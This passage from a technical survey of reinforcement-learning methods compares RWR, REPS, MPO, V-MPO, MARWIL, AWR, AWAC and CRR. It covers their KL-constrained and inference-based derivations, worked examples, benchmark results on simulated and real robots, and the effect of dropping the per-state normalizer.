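The original evaluation of RWR used two simulated arms. Each arm learned first from random movements and then from its own noisy attempts. The policy combined many linear controllers, each with its own β and each responsible for a small region of the arm's positions and velocities. An arm with three joints learned to follow a figure-eight path in about two hours of real-time training, and its commands were almost identical to the analytical optimum. An arm with seven joints trained for about six hours and followed the path almost as well,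 but its commands were further from the optimum. Tests on the physical arm were still in progress. Peters and Schaal did not compare RWR with other learning methods on these tasks, so the results show that it works but not that it is better than the alternatives.

### REPS: limiting the change in states as well as actions

Peters and Schaal worked out RWR only for immediate rewards, although they expected it to extend to delayed ones. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, start from the constrained problem instead, and apply the KL limit to states and actions together. Let ρ(s,a) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, and let ρ_μ(s,a) = d(s)μ(a|s) be the same quantity in the data. REPS maximizes the average reward per step,

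Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) r(s,a), subject to KL(ρ‖ρ_μ) ≤ ε.

The divergence splits into two parts:

KL(ρ‖ρ_μ) = KL(ρ(s)‖d(s)) + Σ_s ρ(s) KL(π(·|s)‖μ(·|s)).

So the limit covers both the change in which states the agent visits and the change in what it does there.

REPS also requires ρ to be possible in the environment. The share of time in each state must equal the share of transitions that lead into it:

Σ_a ρ(s′,a) = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) p(s′|s,a) for every s′.

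With many states, Peters and colleagues impose this only on the averages of chosen features of the state. Each of these conditions has its own Lagrange multiplier, V(s′), and the solution is

ρ(s,a) ∝ ρ_μ(s,a) exp(δ(s,a)/β), where δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s).

The quantity δ is the Bellman error, the amount by which the reward plus the value of the next state exceeds the value of the current one. Dividing ρ by its total in each state gives the policy, which is proportional to μ(a|s) exp(δ(s,a)/β). The dual function is

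g(V, β) = βε + β log Σ_{s,a} ρ_μ(s,a) exp(δ(s,a)/β).

REPS minimizes g over β and V together. The derivative of g with respect to V is zero exactly when the tilted distribution enters each state as often as it leaves, so the minimization chooses V to satisfy this condition. V resembles a value function, but it is not the value function of μ.

In the two-door problem from the previous section, tilting by the reference's advantages with β = 1 cut the probability of continuing to the doors from 0.5 to 0.27. If the agent returns to the start after each run, REPS with β = 1 instead raises that probability to about 0.98. The consistency condition makes V about 5.2 higher at the doors than at the start, so continuing gets credit for the good door that the new policy will choose.

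This calculation uses the true transition probabilities, but in practice REPS averages over observed transitions instead. In a continuous problem, each state-action pair usually occurs only once, so the average is a single outcome and a lucky transition directly increases the exponent, as in the example of the risky action.

Peters and colleagues compared REPS with two policy-gradient methods on three small problems, averaging over 150 runs. REPS learned fastest, although they had tuned the other methods. It also learned faster than SARSA, a value-based method, on a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In a simulation of robot table tennis, REPS learned to choose among many prepared strokes, with a reward of 1 for each successful hit. Its success rate started at about 24%, and it converged too early, at about 39%. With a better initial policy, it reached as much as 59%.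 A KL limit keeps the policy near the data, so a poor initial policy can limit how much it improves.

The REPS paper describes its relation to RWR as "not yet fully understood". RWR minimizes KL(p‖R·p_μ), where p and p_μ are the new and old distributions over runs and R is the reward of a run. This equals KL(p‖p_μ) − E_p[log R], so RWR's distribution step maximizes the expected log reward with a KL penalty. When R = exp(−c/β), log R is −c/β, and the objective becomes the usual one, with −c as the reward. RWR and REPS then have the same target for a single decision with the same β.

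### MPO: several actions per state

MPO brings the E-step and M-step to neural networks. Its data come from a replay buffer, which stores experience from earlier policies, and it learns a Q-function from them. The learning rule, Retrace, corrects for the difference between the old policies and the current one. In Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, the update takes this form:

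1. Draw K states from the replay buffer, and sample N actions in each state from the current policy.
2. Estimate Q for every sampled action, and give action i in state j the weight q_ij = exp(Q_ij/β) / Σ_k exp(Q_kj/β).
3. Adjust β by a few gradient steps on the dual function, so that the average KL divergence of the weights from uniform weights of 1/N stays near ε.
4. Fit the policy by maximizing Σ_j Σ_i q_ij log π_θ(a_i|s_j), while keeping the average of KL(π_old‖π_θ) below a second limit.

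The uniform weights represent the current policy because the actions are sampled from it. If ten samples contain the worst response five times, the middle one three times and the best one twice, then at β = 1 each copy of the worst response gets 3.6% of the weight, each copy of the middle one 9.7%, and each copy of the best one 26.5%. The total weights of the three responses are again 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

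In the E-step, REPS chooses a joint distribution over states and actions, whereas MPO chooses only the conditional distribution q(a|s) and takes the states from the replay buffer. MPO also evaluates actions with the Q-function of the old policy, while REPS solves for V as part of the optimization. Abdolmaleki and colleagues consider this change crucial because the learner can compare many actions in one state without trying them in the environment, which greatly reduces the variance. The Q-function also averages over random outcomes before the exponential is applied, so MPO favors the safe action in the earlier example if the Q estimates are accurate.

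MPO optimizes the bound only partially, because its q takes the best regularized action for one step and assumes the old policy acts afterward. In the two-door problem with β = 1, maximizing the bound over whole runs would make the agent continue with probability 0.9998. MPO's E-step gives only 0.27, the same as the tilted policy.

MPO is named for its M-step, which computes a maximum a posteriori estimate by combining the likelihood with a prior over the parameters. The prior is a Gaussian centered on the current parameters. With the right covariance, its logarithm is approximately a penalty on KL(π_old‖π_θ), which MPO turns into a limit. For Gaussian policies, MPO sets separate limits for the mean and the covariance. On the standard control tasks these were 0.1 and 0.0001, so the policy could shift its actions much faster than it could reduce its exploration. The limit in the E-step does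 not directly control the fitted network, a problem discussed in a later section.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO on 18 simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run, with ten random seeds per task. MPO used the same settings for every task. The competing methods used the same network, each with the settings that worked best for it across all tasks. MPO reached its best performance in fewer than 1,000 trajectories on average, or about a million samples, while PPO was ten times slower in several cases. On a harder task, making a two-legged walker cross obstacles, MPO matched PPO's performance in about 70,000 trajectories, compared with about a million for PPO.

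Much of MPO's gain over PPO comes from reusing old data, which PPO does not do. We can learn more about the update itself by comparing MPO with its own variants. One variant replaced the automatic KL limit with a fixed entropy bonus but kept Retrace and several actions per state. It did well with a bonus tuned for each task, but no single value worked across tasks. Another optimized a Gaussian q directly by gradient ascent, which makes the M-step unnecessary. Its final performance was only slightly worse than MPO's, but it learned more slowly because it needed a tighter KL limit.

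On five Atari games with the same KL limits, MPO matched the best of three value-based methods on Pong and nearly did so on Tennis, with 22.2 points against 23.1. It was well behind on Breakout (360.5 against 748) and Q*bert (10,317 against 23,784).

Implementation details complicate comparisons of this kind, because a benchmark score for MPO depends on its network as well as its update. *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives MPO, AWR and soft actor-critic (SAC) from one objective. SAC fits the policy by minimizing a KL divergence directly, without a separate E-step. The three methods still performed very differently on standard benchmarks. Two network choices that had helped MPO, a smooth activation function and layer normalization, also improved SAC considerably. SAC's tricks, a pessimistic pair of Q-functions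 and a policy that squashes actions into a fixed range, did not transfer well to MPO or AWR.

### V-MPO: learning from the current policy's own data

A Q-function has to estimate the value of actions that the agent never took, which is hard when actions are numerous or observations are complex. *V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki et al., 2019) learns only the state value V(s), using fresh data from a recent policy. The advantage of each action is its observed return over the next several steps, completed with an estimate of V at the end, minus V(s). Because the data contain only one action per state, V-MPO normalizes the weights over the whole batch. Its E-step therefore produces a joint distribution over states and actions, as in REPS, but without the constraint that state visits be consistent with the dynamics.

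V-MPO also discards the half of the batch with the lowest advantages, which improved learning substantially. It keeps the KL limit in the M-step. Without this limit, a simulated humanoid learned poorly on a task that required jumping gaps. Song and colleagues mention earlier attempts to combine REPS with neural networks that did very badly, and they attribute their own success to suitable constraints.

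In a test where a single agent played all 57 Atari games, all 24 V-MPO runs scored higher than the best run of IMPALA, a large-scale policy-gradient system. Each V-MPO run used different fixed settings, while IMPALA adjusted its settings during training. On a humanoid with 22 controllable joints, V-MPO reached a higher final score than MPO but needed far more data.

| Method | What goes into the exponent | What the E-step reweights | How it sets β | KL limit on the fit |
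|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWR | Immediate reward | Sampled actions | Weighted average cost | None |
| REPS | Bellman error | States and actions, with consistent visits | Dual, together with V | None |
| MPO | Learned Q-function | Several actions in each stored state | Dual | Yes |
| V-MPO | Advantage from observed returns | Best half of the batch | Dual | Yes |

### What inference adds to the constrained problem

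For one decision with a given β, the two derivations produce the same update. The normalizer Z(s) is, up to a constant factor, the reference policy's chance of success. The identity in the previous section, which writes the penalized objective as β log Z(s) − β KL(π‖π*), is the EM bound multiplied by β. The derivations also agree over many decisions if q can change only the agent's actions, one step at a time, and not the environment's transitions. MPO restricts q in this way.

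In the constrained problem, the exponential follows from measuring distance by KL divergence, while in the inference model it is an assumption about how success depends on reward. Other assumptions are equally legitimate in the inference model. V-MPO's rule is equivalent to assuming that actions in the lower half never succeed. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also describe weights that depend only on rank, where the i-th best of N sampled actions gets a weight proportional to log((N + 0.5)/i). With four actions, the weights are 53%, 29%, 14% and 4%, whatever the Q-values are. One badly overestimated action can take at most 53% of the weight, whereas exponential weights can give it nearly all of it.

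The inference reading explains the temperature β less naturally. If β is part of the definition of success, it should stay the same during training, but MPO and V-MPO recompute it in each round to meet a KL limit. A run that counts as a likely success in one round may therefore count as an unlikely one in the next. The constrained problem explains β better, as the Lagrange multiplier for the KL limit.

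EM justifies the fitting step more clearly than the constrained derivation does. The constrained derivation ends with π*, and the fit is a later approximation. In EM, both steps raise the same bound, even if the model cannot represent q. Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove that with exact Q-values, an uninformative prior and small enough gradient steps in the M-step, the bound never decreases from one round to the next. The proof does not show that the return of π_θ rises in each round, because the bound is the penalized return of q, while the agent acts with π_θ.

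Separating the steps also makes the policy model easier to change, because the M-step needs only a way to train on weighted examples. Recent papers use this to train generative policies, which can represent several distinct good actions where a Gaussian can represent only one. *FLAG* (2026) combines a KL-limited E-step with a weighted-likelihood M-step for flow policies, which transform random noise into an action. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026) starts from the same exponential model of success to train generative policies stably.

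## MARWIL, AWR, AWAC and CRR: the same weights on logged data

MPO and V-MPO tilt the learner's own policy. Weighted likelihood also works when the reference is the unknown author of logged data, since it needs only that author's actions. Four methods published between 2018 and 2020 rely on this. In each of them the policy update is

maximize the sum of exp(Â(s,a)/β) log π_θ(a|s) over logged pairs (s,a),

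where Â is an estimate of the advantage. MARWIL and AWR compute Â from the returns in the log. AWAC and CRR compute it from a critic, a network trained to predict Q.

### MARWIL: learning from game replays

*Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) introduces monotonic advantage re-weighted imitation learning (MARWIL) to train a game-playing agent from recorded human matches, without a simulator. The reference is the policy that produced the data. The advantage estimate is Â = (R − V(s))/c, where R is the observed discounted return from that step on, V is a network fitted to those returns, and c is a running average of the size of R − V. Dividing by c lets one temperature work for games with different reward scales. The paper writes the weight as exp(βÂ), so its β is an inverse temperature.

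They also show that the exponential is not the only weight that guarantees improvement. Any new policy π̃ will do if it satisfies

g(π̃(a|s)) = g(μ(a|s)) + h(s, A(s,a)),

where g is increasing and h increases with the advantage. The tilted policy is the case g = log and h = A/β − log Z(s). Under any such rule, actions with an advantage above some threshold gain probability and actions below it lose probability. Probability therefore moves only toward better actions, and the average advantage cannot fall below μ's own average, which is zero. The new policy is at least as good as μ from every state.

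A fitted network only approximates the tilted policy, and the paper's second result accounts for the error. The guaranteed improvement is β KL(π*‖μ)/(1 − γ), minus a deduction for the change in visited states and a deduction of √(2δ)M/(1 − γ) for the fitting error. Here δ is the smaller of the two KL divergences between the fitted and the tilted policy, and M is the largest absolute advantage under the fitted policy. The three-response example with β = 1 has only one decision, so γ is zero and the deduction for visited states disappears. The guaranteed gain before the fitting deduction is 0.32 and M is about 1.35, so a δ of only 0.03 cancels it. The bound is loose, since the exact gain is 0.65.

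The main test was a simplified soccer game in which one agent tries to score with no goalkeeper. The agent chooses among dashing, turning and kicking, and sets a direction and a force. At each step, the logged player took an expert action with probability between 10% and 50% and a random one otherwise, with extra noise on the direction and force. Averaged over three runs, MARWIL won more often than plain cloning and two policy-gradient baselines at every noise level.

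An experiment in a driving simulator compared the weighting rules more directly. The log held ten runs by a good rule-based driver and ten runs of random steering. Cloning scored 2,710. One baseline used the same advantages with the linear weight 1 + Â/β, the first-order approximation of the exponential, which can be negative for bad actions. At an inverse temperature of 0.25, the linear weight scored 6,396 and the exponential 5,583. At an inverse temperature of 1, the linear weight scored 7,152 and the exponential 9,492. The exponential's score was still rising at the largest inverse temperature tested, so the experiment does not show where it would peak.

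Wang, Xiong and colleagues also trained an agent for the mobile game King of Glory on millions of replay files containing tens of billions of time steps. In a private test, the agent reached the level of an experienced human player in one-on-one matches. They don't compare this agent with one trained by cloning, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed.

### AWR: a replay buffer as the reference

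MARWIL learns once from a fixed log. AWR, whose derivation appeared earlier, produces its own log and repeats the same fit. In Peng and colleagues' implementation, each iteration has three steps:

1. Collect about 2,000 time steps with the current policy and add them to a replay buffer that keeps the latest 50,000.
2. Fit a value network V to the returns of everything in the buffer.
3. Fit the policy to the whole buffer with weights exp((R − V(s))/β), capped at a maximum so that no single example dominates.

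The return R is a TD(λ) estimate, which mixes observed rewards with predictions from the previous value network to reduce the variance.

The buffer holds data from about 25 successive policies, and the reference is their mixture. If policy π_i contributes a share w_i of the data and visits state s with frequency d_i(s), then

μ(a|s) = Σ_i w_i d_i(s) π_i(a|s) / Σ_j w_j d_j(s).

A policy that often visits a state therefore counts for more there. Peng and colleagues fit one value network to all the data because each policy alone supplies too little. The network's best fit is the average of the old policies' values, with the same weights as the mixture.

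The mixture complicates the advantage, because each return depends on the policy that acted afterward. The exact solution to Peng and colleagues' constrained problem has an average over the stored policies in the exponent, but AWR uses the return of the one policy that took the action. Suppose an old policy goes left 90% of the time and then earns 0 whichever way it went, while a newer one goes right 90% of the time and then always earns 2. Each supplies half of the data, so the mixture goes each way half the time. The direction doesn't affect the reward, so the exact solution leaves the probabilities at 50%. With β = 1, AWR's weights raise the probability of going right to 80%, since the better policy usually went that way. This bias toward actions common among successful policies may be harmless or even useful, but it is not evidence that those actions were better.

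The buffer size also limits how quickly the policy can change. Training could become unstable with a buffer of 5,000 steps, while a buffer of 500,000 made it stable but slower, because old data kept the reference policy from changing quickly. The table shows final average returns over five random seeds on standard simulated tasks.

| Task | RWR | PPO | TD3 | SAC | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 1,161 | 4,285 | 5,909 | 5,067 |
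| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 4,920 | 4,309 | 9,297 | 9,136 |
| Hopper | 605 | 1,391 | 935 | 2,769 | 3,405 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 695 | 81 | 8,048 | 4,996 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 121 | – | – | 229 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 2,617 | 4,212 | 5,805 | 5,813 |

TD3 and SAC learn Q-functions and do not apply easily to LunarLander's discrete actions. AWR beat RWR and PPO on every task. Its final scores were close to SAC's on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, higher on Hopper, and lower on Ant and especially Humanoid. SAC and TD3 also needed less data than AWR. DDPG, also value-based, had the highest HalfCheetah score, 10,563, but did poorly on most of the other tasks. Peng and colleagues tried to include MPO, the method closest to AWR, but could not reproduce its published results, so the table does not compare the two.

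RWR is less consistently weak on a harder set of tasks, where simulated characters imitate recorded motions. On a scale from 0 to 1, RWR scored 0.03 on a humanoid cartwheel, compared with 0.78 for AWR and 0.76 for PPO. With a simulated dog, RWR matched or slightly beat PPO on all three motions and tied with AWR on one of them.

Peng and colleagues also trained AWR, unchanged, on fixed logs of a million steps from policies trained with SAC. The learned policies performed as well as or better than the policies that generated the data, and comparably to two methods designed for offline learning.

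### AWAC: a learned critic and continued practice

Observed returns measure what an old policy achieved after an action, so they become outdated as the learner improves. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) replaces them with a learned Q-function, in a setting where a robot trains on past data and then continues to practice.

The AWAC (advantage weighted actor critic) paper first tested existing methods on HalfCheetah, with 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker trajectories. AWR and MARWIL learned about ten times more slowly than methods with a learned Q-function. SAC gained almost nothing from the data, and when it started from a cloned policy, its performance fell at first. BEAR, an offline method that models the policy that generated the data and keeps the learned policy close to that model, started well but improved slowly during online training. Its model fitted the data worse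 and worse as new experience arrived. AWAC computes its weights without such a model.

AWAC alternates two updates. It fits Q to the usual Bellman target, with the next action drawn from the current policy, and it fits the policy to stored actions with weights exp(A/β), where A is the current policy's advantage. The reference is the mixture of policies that generated the buffer. At first these are the demonstrators' policies, and later they also include the robot's own earlier policies.

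The hardest simulated tests required a five-fingered hand with 28 degrees of freedom to turn a pen to a given orientation, open a latched door, or move a ball to a target, with reward only for success. The data for each task were 25 human demonstrations and 500 trajectories from a policy that cloned them. AWAC solved the pen task after 120,000 steps of practice, equivalent to about 20 minutes. After 800,000 steps it succeeded 98% of the time with the pen and 95% with the door, and after 4 million steps it succeeded 54% of the time with the ball. Most other methods, including AWR, made some progress on the pen task but largely failed on the other two within the time considered.

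AWAC can also start from poor data. It learned faster than the alternatives on a simulated task of pushing an object to a target, starting with 500 trajectories from a random process. On easier locomotion tasks, several other methods matched it.

Nair and colleagues then tested AWAC on three real robots: a three-fingered claw turning a valve, an arm opening a drawer, and a four-fingered hand repositioning an object. Each started with 10 to 19 demonstrations and between 50 and 500 trajectories from an imitation policy. AWAC was competent after offline training and improved steadily with practice. Behavior cloning followed by SAC, and SAC with an added cloning loss, improved slowly or not at all. The trials did not include AWR or the methods designed for offline learning because hardware time was limited.

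### CRR: keeping or discarding logged actions

Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, developed almost the same method at the same time. Critic regularized regression (CRR) learns only from a fixed log. Its advantage estimate is Q(s,a) minus the average Q of four actions sampled from the current policy. They call the weight a filter and compare these versions:

- The exponential filter is exp(Â/β), capped at 20. With this filter, CRR's policy update is the same as AWAC's.
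- The binary filter is 1 if Â > 0 and 0 otherwise, so the policy clones only those logged actions that the critic rates above the policy's own average.
- The "binary max" filter is stricter. It replaces the average Q of the four sampled actions with the highest.

CRR derives its exponential filter by maximizing an objective that its Equation 5 gives as E_q[Q] + β KL(q‖μ), where q is the policy being chosen. The plus sign must be a misprint. It would reward moving away from the data, and since KL is convex, the maximum would be a policy that always takes a single action. The stated solution, q ∝ μ exp(Q/β), maximizes the objective with a minus sign. AWAC's appendix also mistakenly reverses the signs of the KL terms in the derivative of the Lagrangian, though the solution it gives is correct.

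CRR also uses the critic when the policy acts, sampling several actions from the fitted policy and choosing one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). This is a second tilt, with the fitted policy as its reference. The scores below include this step and come from policies run without exploration noise on simulated tasks. The data come from the training histories of other agents.

| Task | Cloning | Exponential | Binary | Binary max |
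|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 386 | 664 | 860 | 858 |
| Walker Stand | 386 | 797 | 881 | 929 |
| Cheetah Run | 407 | 577 | 453 | 415 |
| Humanoid Run | 382 | 586 | 412 | 226 |
| Humanoid Corridor | 220 | 918 | 484 | 245 |
| Humanoid Gaps | 149 | 546 | 149 | 33 |
| Rodent Two Tap | 325 | 543 | 615 | 588 |

The binary filters did better on most of the simpler tasks, and the exponential filter did much better on the humanoid ones. Wang, Novikov and colleagues suggest that simple tasks need few examples, so discarding every mediocre action helps, whereas the exponential filter still copies some of them. On hard tasks, the binary filters may leave too little data to learn from. On Humanoid Run, the binary filter kept only 10% to 12% of the logged actions, and its strict version kept 2% to 5%. These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the experiments did not vary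 the amount of data separately from the filter.

Their critic also appeared to overrate logged actions. As the policy improves, fewer logged actions should beat it, so the share that passes the filter should fall, but in their runs it rose. The strict filter partly compensates for this, which may be another reason it succeeded on the simpler tasks.

These scores overstate what an offline learner can achieve. For each of three seeds, Wang, Novikov and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 50,000 training steps, ran each copy for 300 episodes, and reported the best copy's score. A hospital or factory that cannot test policies could not choose the best copy this way.

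Implementation also has a large effect on CRR's results. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested 20 implementation choices on the locomotion tasks of D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. They raised CRR's total score from 525.2 to 702.3 without changing its weighting rule. The two most important changes were taking the lower of two Q estimates and normalizing the network activations. Removing them individually lowered the improved score by 20.8% and 16.5%. The improved CRR slightly outperformed implicit Q-learning (IQL), which scored 692.4 and had been well ahead of the original CRR. IQL uses the same exponential weights but trains its critic only on logged actions. A difference of this size between two published methods may therefore have nothing to do with how they weight examples.

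### When the advantage belongs to another policy

MARWIL's exponent is the advantage of the policy that produced the data, so the improvement guarantee applies to the exact tilted policy. AWAC and CRR tilt the same kind of reference policy by the advantage of the current policy, π_k. In a problem with a single decision, both choices give the same tilted policy, because the two advantages differ only by a constant across actions, which normalization removes. With several decisions, the advantages can differ by more than a constant, because the values of later states depend on which policy is followed from there.

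The guarantee relied on μ's advantages averaging to zero under μ. If A_k is the advantage of π_k, the same identity gives

Σ_a π*(a|s) A_k(s,a) = Σ_a μ(a|s) A_k(s,a) + β[KL(π*‖μ) + KL(μ‖π*)].

If the left-hand side is nonnegative in every state, the new policy is at least as good as π_k. But the average of A_k under μ becomes negative once π_k is better than μ, and may outweigh the KL terms.

Suppose an agent can stop for a reward of 3 or enter a room with two doors, which give rewards of 2 and −8. The reference chooses at random in both places, so its return is 0. Under the reference, entering the room is worth −3, so stopping is better by 6. With β = 1, the first tilted policy stops 99.75% of the time, and if it enters, it almost always takes the good door. Its return is 3.00. Under this policy the room is worth 2, so stopping is better by only 1. The second tilted policy starts from the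 same random reference, so it stops just 73% of the time. Its return falls to 2.73, and further rounds don't change the policy.

Wang, Novikov and colleagues prove that no round of CRR makes the policy worse when states and actions are finite and Q is exact for the transitions in the data. Their proof for the exponential filter assumes a hard KL limit in each state instead of a fixed temperature. The current policy always satisfies that limit, so the next one can't be worse. In the example, holding the KL divergence at its first-round value would require lowering β from 1 to about 1/6, and the return would stay at 3.00. But Wang, Novikov and colleagues ran CRR with β fixed at 1, and Nair and colleagues fixed it at 0.3 or 1, so the exponential proof covers neither algorithm as used. The binary filter has no temperature, and its guarantee needs no KL limit. It copies only actions at least as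 good as the current policy's average, so with exact Q-values the next policy can't be worse.

A weaker guarantee holds at a fixed temperature. If the policy stops changing between rounds, π* and π_k are the same and the left-hand side of the identity is zero. The actions of μ then have a nonpositive average advantage in every state, so by the performance-difference lemma the final policy is at least as good as μ. In a task with a fixed log, at most H decisions and no repeated states, the policy stops changing after at most H rounds, because the values of the last decisions never change and each round fixes the decisions one step earlier. If AWAC continues to collect data, the new data bring the reference closer to the current policy, which narrows the mismatch.

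### The methods side by side

Lee, Devin and colleagues (2022) write MPO, CRR and AWAC as one objective in *How to Spend Your Robot Time*. All three fit a policy to actions from a reference, weighted by an exponential of Q. They differ in the reference and the data source. The table extends this comparison back to RWR.

| Method | Reference policy | What goes into the exponent | Is it the reference's own advantage? | How it sets β |
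|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWR | Current policy | Immediate reward | Yes, up to a constant in each state | Weighted average cost |
| REPS | Policy behind the latest data, including its state visits | Bellman error | No, V anticipates the new policy | Dual |
| MPO | Current policy | Learned Q-function | Yes, up to a constant in each state | Dual |
| V-MPO | Recent policy | Observed returns minus fitted V | Yes, estimated | Dual |
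| MARWIL | Author of the log | Observed returns minus fitted V, rescaled | Yes, estimated | Fixed |
| AWR | Mixture of policies in the buffer | Observed returns minus fitted average V | Approximately | Fixed |
| AWAC | Mixture of past data and own practice | Learned Q minus the current policy's value | No | Fixed |
| CRR (exponential) | Author of the log | Learned Q minus average Q of sampled actions | No | Fixed |

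### Use on robots

Collecting data on real robots is slow. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm that stacked one object on another using camera images took just under a day to make 1,000 attempts. They started with a mediocre teacher policy trained in simulation and used CRR to learn offline from 35,000 of its attempts. On three difficult sets of objects, CRR raised the success rate from 40% to 48%, from 37% to 59%, and from 40% to 61%. On two easier sets, the gain was about five or six percentage points.

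They then changed the reference. One variant of MPO took a mixture of the current policy and the teacher as its reference, and used 10,000 of the 35,000 attempts for its own practice. It succeeded 82% of the time on the first set, far more often than CRR, but slightly less often than CRR on two of the others. Each variant had only one training run with practice. Lee and colleagues suspect that CRR suffered because the teacher acted without any randomness when recording its attempts. Weighting can only favor actions already in the log, and a teacher that always acts the same way in a given situation provides few alternatives.

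*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weights to train robots that must search for an object before they can grasp it. The policy gets only the observations the robot will have in use, such as the view from a wrist camera. During training, the critic also gets extra information, such as the position of the hidden object. The weight is exp(A/β), with A computed from this fuller information, and the critic is trained with IQL.

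Their theorem equates this weighted loss with a KL-constrained problem, but the two generally have different solutions. Because the policy cannot see the hidden object, the exponent in the constrained solution contains the advantage averaged over the object's possible locations. The weighted loss averages the exponentials instead, so it favors actions with a very high advantage in a few locations, just as RWR favors a risky action over a safe one with a higher average reward. The two solutions are close when β is large compared with how much the advantage varies across locations.

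The extra information still helped in practice. In one test, a real arm had to pick up an object without a camera, knowing only its own joint positions and the object's starting position. After offline training and 1,200 steps of practice, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 55% for the same method without the extra information and 41% for cloning.

In four search tasks with a real robot arm, Hu and colleagues' policy found the object and then handed over to π0, a general-purpose manipulation model, for the grasp. They trained the search policy offline on 30 to 150 demonstrations per task. The combination succeeded in 40% to 50% of trials, and π0 alone in 10% to 33%. A hand-written program that checked every hiding place succeeded about as often on two tasks but took roughly three to four times as many steps. With the same weights but no extra information for the critic, success ranged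 from 0% to 40%, so most of the gain came from a better advantage estimate. Hu and colleagues propose using their method to fine-tune a model like π0 directly. Because π0 generates actions with a flow model, this would require a weighted fit like the one *FLAG* (2026) uses for flow policies.

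## The baseline, the normalizer and noisy returns

RWR exponentiates the reward itself, whereas AWR first subtracts a baseline V(s), the reference policy's average return in state s. The baseline doesn't change the tilted policy, because it cancels in Z(s), as would any constant added to all the advantages in a state. Peng and colleagues trace the difference between the methods to their objectives. AWR maximizes the expected improvement J(π) − J(μ), while RWR, REPS and MPO maximize the expected return J(π). The same policy maximizes both, because J(μ) does not depend on π.

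Yet when Peng and colleagues removed the baseline from AWR, its performance dropped noticeably. They consider the baseline and the replay buffer the two most important parts of the method.

### The missing normalizer

The explanation lies in the fitting step. Peng and colleagues' Equation 9 minimizes the average of KL(π*‖π_θ) over states, which means maximizing

Σ_s d(s) Σ_a μ(a|s) [exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s)] log π_θ(a|s).

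Their Equation 10 is the same expression without Z(s), and they give no reason for dropping it. Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026), in *FERPO*, a method for simulated robot control, show that dropping the normalizer multiplies each state's contribution to the loss by Z(s). If ℓ(s) is the loss in state s under the exact objective, the loss without the normalizer is Σ_s d(s) Z(s) ℓ(s).

Without a baseline, this factor can be very large. The normalizer for raw returns equals exp(V(s)/β) times the normalizer for advantages, so with β = 1, a state whose returns are all 10 higher gets e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight. Peng and colleagues used β = 0.05, at which a difference of 0.5 has the same effect. In a minibatch of 256, one example with 22,000 times the weight of each of the others supplies about 99% of the total. But a state's high value is no reason to give more weight to the action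 chosen there.

Suppose a model has a single parameter p, the probability of giving response A to either of two prompts, and the reference chooses A and B with equal probability. For the first prompt, A earns 1 and B earns 0. For the second, A earns 10 and B earns 11. With β = 1, the tilted policy chooses A 73% of the time for the first prompt and 27% for the second, so the best fit under the exact objective is p = 50%. With raw rewards and no normalizer, the second prompt outweighs the first so heavily that the best fit is p = 27%. Using advantages instead, which are ±0.5 for both prompts, gives p = 50% again.

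AWR also caps its weights at 20, and at β = 0.05 a weight reaches the cap once the exponentiated quantity exceeds 0.15. Without a baseline, that quantity is the raw return, so if nearly all returns are above 0.15, nearly every example gets the same weight and training becomes close to plain behavior cloning. The ablation does not show whether this problem or the previous one caused the drop.

### How far advantages solve the problem

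Advantages average to zero under the reference policy, so the first-order term in the expansion of Z(s) vanishes:

Z(s) = Σ_a μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β) ≈ 1 + Var(A)/(2β²).

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) uses essentially this expansion to justify setting Z(s) to 1, since raising β makes the correction as small as desired. At low temperatures, the approximation fails. These are the values for the three responses:

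| β | 1 + Var(A)/(2β²) | Exact Z |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.012 | 1.013 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 134 |

A state whose actions differ widely in value therefore still counts more than one whose actions are all alike. If the rewards for the second prompt in the one-parameter example were 10 for A and 14 for B, the exact objective would give p = 37%, and advantage weights without the normalizer would give 18%. Extra weight on states where the choice of action matters most may be welcome, but it results from omitting the normalizer, and its size depends on β.

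AWAC and CRR subtract the value of the current policy, which can differ from the reference's average. If the current policy is better than the data by δ(s), the advantages average −δ(s) under the reference, and Z(s) is multiplied by exp(−δ(s)/β). At β = 0.3, which Nair and colleagues used for manipulation tasks, a state with δ(s) = 1 counts about 1/28 as much as it would with the reference's own baseline. Errors in a learned baseline also multiply all the weights in a state by one factor, so they distort how much the state counts without changing which of its actions gain probability.

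The state weighting doesn't matter if the model can match the tilted policy in every state, because all positive weights then give the same optimum. It matters when states share parameters and the model must compromise between them, or when training stops before the fit is complete. According to Sanokowski and colleagues, the size of the effect depends on how much Z(s) varies and on whether different states push the parameters in the same direction.

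### Whether to put the normalizer back

Nair and colleagues tried dividing AWAC's weights by an estimate of Z(s). Success rates on the pen, door and ball tasks fell from 98%, 95% and 54% to 84%, 0% and 0%. They suspect that errors in the estimate hurt performance more than the correction helped.

Their estimate averaged exp(A/β) over ten actions from the learned policy, although Z(s) is an average over the reference. If the advantages are exact for the current policy, the learned policy's average is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality. In states where that policy outperforms the data, the true Z(s) can be far below 1, so dividing by the estimate lowers a weight that the exact correction would raise. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against the exact normalizer.

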